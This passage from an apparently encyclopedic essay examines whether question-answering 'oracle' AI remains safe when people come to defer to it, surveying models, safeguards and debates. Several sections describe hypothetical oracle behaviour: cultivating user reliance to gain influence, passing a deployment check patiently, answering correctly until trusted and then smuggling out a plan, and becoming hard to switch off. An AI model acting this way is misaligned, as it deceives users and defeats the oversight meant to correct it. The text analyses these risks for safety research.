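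If left alone, the user in the example would always choose a hard task that she values, but the oracle steers her towards an easier one. At ε = 0.47, she can count on doing the hard task only 53% of the time. Oberman measures her power by what she can guarantee whatever the oracle recommends, so she loses as much power to a benign oracle as to a harmful one. A benign oracle would leave her no worse off in practice, but she could not resist its influence if it became harmful.

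### What a check, a cap and a reset can do

One of the three safeguards Oberman compares is a check at deployment that users do not yet follow the oracle much and that no single message can shift their behaviour by more than ε. Every message passes the second test automatically, because advice has no effect on a user who ignores it. The first test measures only how much users follow the oracle at deployment, and the oracle later changes this. A message meant to build the user's trust can recommend what the user was already about to do, so it has no immediate effect on behaviour. For any loss short of total, a patient enough oracle can pass the check and eventually cause a larger one.

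A cap keeps ε below a fixed level whatever happens in the conversation. A hospital might, for example, make its doctors decide nine cases in ten without the oracle. This limits the control users can lose from then on, but only loosely over long relationships. Oberman's general bound on the loss is the cap divided by (1 − γ)², while the most anyone can lose is 1/(1 − γ). The bound is therefore informative only if the cap is below 1 − γ, which is 5% in the example. A cap may also leave the oracle with an incentive to build reliance up to the permitted level.

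Resetting ε to a low level at regular intervals removes the incentive to cultivate if the intervals are short enough, as in the 15-round sessions. Resets do not limit influence within a session, and that influence may be large if the user already trusts the oracle when the session begins.

Neither a cap on the chance that advice is followed nor a reset reverses outcomes the oracle has already influenced. For example, an oracle might advise a city every month to scrap its trams, which the city could not afford to rebuild. If the council has a 5% chance of following the advice each time, the chance that the trams survive fifty months is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, even though the council never exceeds a cap of 5%.

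### Testing the model's assumptions

Oberman assumes that approval rises with reliance but does not measure it. The nearest evidence comes from Sharma and colleagues, who found that users gave more thumbs-up to conversations in which they risked giving up their own judgement. The researchers also tested a preference model, a program that predicts which responses people will favour and supplies the reward in training. It sometimes scored the more disempowering response higher, although its developers had trained it for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants reported more trust in a sycophantic model. None of these studies tested the assumption directly by having reliant and independent users rate the same answer.

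The assumption that cultivation reduces immediate approval may be too optimistic. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 people talk to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. If flattery immediately increases approval, then c, the approval lost now, is zero or negative. Even an impatient oracle would then cultivate, and short sessions would not remove its incentive to do so.

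In a three-week study by the same researchers, the chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations, yet people who used the sycophantic or the neutral one felt increasingly understood by it. Resetting a machine by wiping its memory may therefore not necessarily undo its effect on the user. However, participants' intention to act on the advice, the measure closest to ε, did not rise over the three weeks. That counts against reliance growing steadily with use, at least over so short a period.

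The user in the model either obeys the advice or ignores it completely. A real driver whose satnav tells her to turn left might guess that there is traffic ahead and find her own way round it. Oberman shows that someone who can respond like this keeps at least as much power as the model gives her, so the model may overstate her loss. The model also leaves out the decline of her skills, which makes her loss larger than it predicts. A driver who has forgotten the roads does worse even on days when she ignores the satnav, and neither a cap nor a reset restores her knowledge.

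A more serious gap is that reliance in the model never depends on the quality of the advice. A plain, helpful answer builds no reliance, so an honest oracle's influence never grows. Yet Oberman's example is a driver who stops checking directions because they are usually right, and the argument about authority depends on the same habit. Removing the oracle's incentive to cultivate reliance would not prevent this kind.

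### An oracle that waits

An oracle with aims in the outside world would value its users' reliance as a means to those aims. Oberman proves that a higher ε never leaves an oracle less able to steer events, provided that it can recommend anything the user might have done anyway. This is because the oracle can then always advise her to do what she would have done without it.

An oracle that can only answer yes or no could still give people a plan that would achieve its aim if they carried it out. It would first answer every question correctly until they trusted it completely. Any plan can be written as a string of ones and zeros, so a long enough series of answers could then convey it. If people became suspicious, the oracle could return to correct answers for a while. Eventually they would carry out the plan without seeing where it leads.

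This sketch shows that a narrow channel does not guarantee safety, but it assumes a great deal. People choose the questions, and they are unlikely to ask whether the first binary digit of an unknown plan is a one. At eight digits a character, a 3,000-character page would take 24,000 such questions. The oracle could more easily slant its answers to questions people were already asking, such as which of two research projects to fund. It would still have to foresee how people would react, and the sketch does not explain how the oracle came to have the aim.

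If an oracle did have such an aim, a good record would not reveal it. Suppose people think there is a 1% chance that their oracle is biding its time. It would answer the next thousand questions correctly either way, so after a thousand correct answers the chance is still 1%. The record is good evidence of the oracle's ability, and it may persuade people to stop checking even though it is no evidence of the oracle's intentions.

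### Whether people could stop

People might depend on an oracle too heavily to reset it or switch it off, even after discovering that it was biased or had aims of its own. Sotala and Yampolskiy expect AGIs in general to become harder to replace as people rely on them more, even if the AGIs stop being subservient.

The oracle could become hard to switch off without doing anything to protect itself. Suppose that the doctors in the thousand hospitals lose practice and their error rate rises from 20% to 30%. Then the oracle develops a fault and starts to err 25% of the time. Switching it off would have reduced errors when the doctors were in practice, but now it would increase them. Managers might therefore keep the oracle even if they knew it was faulty. They could retrain the doctors, but they would have to pay for the training and accept more errors in the meantime.

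*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the worry to whole societies. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and any of them can refuse to cooperate. If AI did most of the work, governments would need people less and might become less responsive to them, as states that live on oil revenue tend to be. Politicians might still pass laws, but they would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law was.

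This can happen without an AI seizing power. Companies and governments that insist on human involvement lose ground to rivals that do not, and a remedy in one area can reduce people's influence in another. For example, if the state supports everyone who has lost a job to AI, people depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

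Much of their argument concerns AI that does people's work as well as advising them, so only part of it applies to oracles. In a world of pure oracles, people would still drive the lorries and staff the police, and governments would still need their cooperation. These workers could still refuse, though they might seldom do so if they also asked the oracle whether to refuse. A cap on influence faces the same difficulty because, as Oberman acknowledges, the people enforcing it would themselves be users.

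*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. But dependence on an oracle does not require continued progress, because doctors could lose their skills by relying on a machine that never improved. An interruption could still help, since a long outage would force doctors to practise again.

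## Replies to the argument, and proposed safeguards

Some critics think people would stay in charge of a machine that explains itself. Others accept that people would follow an oracle but see nothing wrong with that, or deny that this influence amounts to control.

### A tool that shows its reasons

Karnofsky proposed tool AI in 2012, in a critique of the Singularity Institute, the AI safety organisation where Yudkowsky worked. His example was Google Maps, which he describes in the passage that opens *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* as far more intelligent than he is at planning routes, though he can use or discard the route it gives him. Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* (2012) quotes his definition, in which a tool displays the best action, its likely intermediate results and other actions that would score well. The traffic engineer could see why the tool favours one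 timetable and how much worse the next best one is.

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, objected that the reasons for a useful plan may be too complex for anyone to follow. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and its user asks why, the full answer is a search through billions of possible continuations. If an oracle proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to work out for themselves that the protein will fold as promised. They could still make the protein and test it, as they do with drugs whose workings nobody understands, but a government can't first test a plan that it can carry out only once.

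Designers might respond by requiring every plan to be understandable. Yudkowsky thinks this would cause new failures, and gives an example from a reader. A man asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease, and the oracle tells him that he will die soon whatever he does. He understands the answer and takes his own life, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. The oracle had searched for an answer that would achieve the stated aim once he read it, and this one worked by making him despair. A tool that ignored its reader's reaction would avoid this failure, but it also could not check whether he had understood.

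Armstrong objects that readers would depend on the tool's summary to tell them where a plan's steps lead. An efficient plan for preventing human suffering, for example, might consist of steps like funding a certain laboratory and emailing a certain politician. Readers could not compare several styles of summary to find the most honest one, because they would not understand the plan being summarized. Armstrong thinks spot checks would help only a little. He also points out that most plans would work better with the AI overseeing them, so even a tool with no goals would tend to recommend plans that keep people coming back to it.

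Some readers replied that Armstrong had assumed an opaque machine, while Karnofsky had imagined one whose reasoning people could inspect. Much of the disagreement comes from this difference, and Karnofsky seems to be right about routes and timetables. But visible reasoning helps only people who read it. An engineer with time to spare may read it, but an official who has forty cases to close and will be blamed only for departing from the advice probably won't.

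### Deferring to a better judge

Most people follow their doctor's advice without checking it, and they are usually right to. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz explained why in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). On his account, an authority is normally legitimate if a person would act better on the reasons that already apply to her by following its directives than by judging for herself. The directive then replaces her own weighing of those reasons instead of adding one more consideration to it. An oracle that is right 95% of the time seems to pass this test easily for someone who is right 80% of the time.

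Raz added the condition that getting the matter right must be more important than deciding it for oneself. An oracle could therefore have legitimate authority over the dose of a drug but not over whom to marry. Its authority would also vary from person to person, since a pharmacologist who knows more than the oracle about a drug has no reason to obey it.

In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski extended Raz's account from what people do to what they believe. Jennifer Lackey has objected that someone who lets an authority's word replace all her own reasons has none left for recognising an outrageous claim. Lackey would treat experts as advisers, whose word is evidence to weigh. Her objection applies whether or not an AI has beliefs to pass on, because it concerns the person who defers.

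A patient who defers completely to her doctor has some protection that an oracle's users might lack. The doctor's authority is limited to medicine, other doctors can recognize incompetence, and the patient can get a second opinion. An oracle's authority could extend to every subject, including whether to go on trusting the oracle. If everyone consults the same oracle, nobody can get an independent second opinion from it. And if it is far more capable than any person, nobody can tell good advice from bad until they see the results. For advice on writing a constitution, that may take decades.

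This reply also leaves most of the argument undisputed. On this view, people would still follow the oracle and its answers would still settle outcomes, but people might be right to follow it. By Raz's test, they would be right only if following the answers helped them act on the reasons that apply to them, including moral reasons. To meet this condition in every area of life, an oracle would need safe values, which is the argument's conclusion.

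### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies' leaders have argued in public about whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some of Anthropic's employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand over authority to such systems. She cited a remark by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that people will want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they decide worse, which is close to Raz's condition. A spokesperson told her that Amodei has often advocated human control of AI, and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a handover of society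 to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

Amodei rejected the report the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he called it "absurd" to suggest he favours surrendering human free will, and said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes even if another arrangement were more efficient. He opposes AI that governs society, but thinks more autonomy is often desirable, and will save lives, when AI completes a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he also accuses rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different. Axios stood by its reporting. Five days later, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's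 *People must remain in control of the future* that AI should maximise human empowerment, and that this is a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

These leaders all say they oppose a handover. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks one can reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by others at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, doubts that any of the companies has a stable alternative other than not building superintelligence. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks many in the industry expect a handover because it seems inevitable to them, whether or not they like it.

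According to the argument, oracles would gain authority without anyone deciding to give it to them. A minister who asks an oracle about every bill and always follows its advice keeps all her legal powers, and voters can still remove her. Each time, she delegates only the analysis of a bill. Amodei's distinction works well for cars, where crash statistics can show whether the machine is the better driver, but less well for advice about governing, because the output of that task is government policy.

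### Influence without aims

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed an oracle that would have influence but no aims. One part of their "Scientist AI" would form theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. They would train it to explain the world, not to imitate or please people.

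People's deference gives a Scientist AI influence, but unlike an agent, it does nothing to keep that influence when they stop deferring. Suppose an agent aims to get a street closed, and a traffic engineer has resolved never to close a street on a machine's advice. The agent would look for other advice that leads to the same result, such as recommending roadworks that happen to block the street. A Scientist AI would give the same traffic forecast whatever she meant to do with it, and if she ignored the forecast, the street would stay open.

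If designers could build such a machine, it would not try to make people rely on it, slant its answers to obtain computing power or wait for a chance to pursue a hidden aim. But it would still make some errors, and a thousand hospitals that followed its advice would all make the same ones. Doctors would still get out of practice, and some forecasts would come true only because people had heard them.

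Users can also reintroduce aims through their questions. If the engineer asks for the best timetable and carries out the answer without reading it, she and the machine together behave much like an agent, with her supplying the aim and the machine finding the means. If she asks how to get the timetable past a hostile council, the council's resistance becomes one of the obstacles the machine has to find a way around. Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* (2014) adds that the best plan for almost any goal would use the AI itself, since it is the most effective resource its owner has.

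Bengio's design therefore answers the argument better when people ask for forecasts than when they ask for plans. A machine that only forecasts needs to be accurate, but it doesn't need good values as long as people decide which outcomes they want. It would need good values if people started asking it what they ought to want.

### Safer than an agent, for as long as it stays an oracle

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded in 2012 that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous, and Sotala and Yampolskiy agreed. Armstrong illustrated the safety advantage with a plan to kill a long list of people one at a time. An agent could start carrying out the plan itself, but people following a tool's instructions, even disguised ones, would grow suspicious after the first two deaths and stop. A tool's plan would therefore succeed only if people didn't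 want to stop it until it was too late. Partly for this reason, he thought a tool was only slightly safer than a free agent.

The argument about authority shows that restricting a machine to answering questions leaves much of the danger in place, but it gives no reason to prefer an agent. An oracle could be the worse choice only if the restriction made people careless. For example, a government that would never let an agent run its power grid might follow an oracle's instructions for running it without taking any precautions.

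Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that AIs limited to computation in support of humans will be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than ones that act. If that is right, a company that keeps its AI as an oracle will also lose business to companies that let theirs act.

### Questions people can check, and random checks

Yampolskiy has proposed asking a superintelligence only questions that people could answer without one. A researcher with two possible cures for cancer might ask which to pursue first, and the answer would only speed up a discovery she could have made anyway. This restriction rules out plans beyond human comprehension. It does little against deference, because she may not check the answer even though she could.

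A stricter rule would allow only questions whose answers are easy to check and whose consequences people can undo. Some problems are hard to solve even though anyone can check the solution. Yudkowsky recalls that it took about thirty years to establish that the hardest positions of a Rubik's Cube need exactly 20 moves, but a child can check a 20-move solution by turning the cube. As for undoing consequences, the engineer can try a new timetable for a week and go back to the old one, but a city can't scrap its trams for a week and then bring them back. The rule would exclude many of the questions people would most want to ask an oracle, such as how to prevent a war.

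Random checks work on any question whose answer someone can eventually establish. Suppose inspectors pick 1,000 of an oracle's answers at random and find no errors. If its true error rate were 0.3%, they would have had only a 5% chance of finding none (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰), so they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.3%. An oracle that answers a million questions a day could still make almost 3,000 errors in that time. And if one question in 10,000 is a matter of life and death, the sample has a 90% chance of containing none of them. Inspectors could sample such questions separately, but they would often have no right answer to compare with the oracle's.

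A check that finds no problems could also make people defer more to the oracle, since it gives them another reason to trust it. The checks might do more good by keeping the inspectors in practice, provided the inspectors write down their own answers before seeing the oracle's.

### Several oracles

Users could put the same question to several oracles and compare the answers. Suppose three oracles are each wrong on 5% of yes/no questions. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong on only one question in 8,000. But if their developers trained them on much the same data, all three might be wrong on 4% of questions. Users who trusted every unanimous answer would then be wrong about 4% of the time, almost as often as if they had asked one oracle.

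Disagreement between oracles would interrupt deference because the user would have to choose between their answers. The independent oracles would disagree on about 14% of questions, and the similar ones on about 3%. Even then, the user might go with the majority, and so defer to a panel instead of one machine. Using several oracles would at least provide rivals able to judge one another, which a single superhuman oracle would lack.

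### Oracles with nothing to gain from their readers

Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe two designs meant to remove an oracle's incentive to manipulate people. One, the counterfactual oracle, answers as if nobody would read the answer. Occasionally, at random, the system hides an answer from everyone, waits for the outcome, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise, it gives no reward and switches the oracle off before anyone reads the answer. The oracle can therefore gain nothing from its readers' behaviour. Its reward in the hidden cases might be −(F − o)², where o is its forecast and F is the true value. On average, this reward is highest when o equals the expected value of F in a world where nobody saw the forecast.

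The counterfactual oracle design prevents manipulation but not honest over-reliance, since people may still follow every answer they are shown. The more closely they follow the answers, the less accurate the answers would become. In the simulation of company profits, the oracle forecasts the profit a company would make if nobody saw the forecast, but investors do see it and the profit changes. One benefit of hiding some answers is that people must occasionally manage without the oracle.

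The design also works only for questions whose answers an automatic system can later measure. If a doctor asks whether a treatment will work and the oracle's answer is one of those hidden, someone has to give the treatment anyway and record the result. No one may ask a second oracle the same question either, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

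Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe, such as "yes" and "no", and its reward depends only on that answer. If two such oracles each supply half of a longer answer, and nobody can check the first half separately, they could together deliver a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against questions where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it, and there are more such questions when people defer to the oracle.

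One proposed safeguard, for a question such as which research project to fund, is to fund a randomly chosen project alongside the oracle's choice and reward the oracle for how much better its choice does. The comparison would also show users whether following the oracle was worthwhile. However, the low-bandwidth design makes deference worse in another way. Karnofsky wanted the machine to display its reasons, but a bare "yes" gives a reader nothing to evaluate, so she can only accept or reject it.

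### Options instead of verdicts

An oracle could also lay out the considerations and leave the choice to the user, as in the alternative roles that Cheng and colleagues describe for chatbots. The user would at least have to make a decision. But the oracle still determines what is on the list and in what order, and Armstrong notes that the good options might not appear at all. The user can also ask which option the oracle would pick, and a company whose chatbot refused to answer might lose that user to a competitor.

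Some developers have written a preference for users' own judgement into their rules. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI names human agency as one of the five values around which it organises its public description of how its models should behave. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and OpenAI added default behaviours to support it.

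The new Spec, however, is founded on faithfulness to human intent, which conflicts with exercising people's judgement when they want to be told what to do. If a user writes that she is tired of thinking about a job offer and wants a yes or no, a verdict would respect her intention but wouldn't exercise her judgement as a list of considerations would. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version much like the old one, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) that OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully live up to the new Spec.

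Researchers could test whether such rules reduce deference by planting errors in a chatbot's answers, as in the trial with doctors in Pakistan. They could then compare how often people adopt the errors with and without the new defaults.
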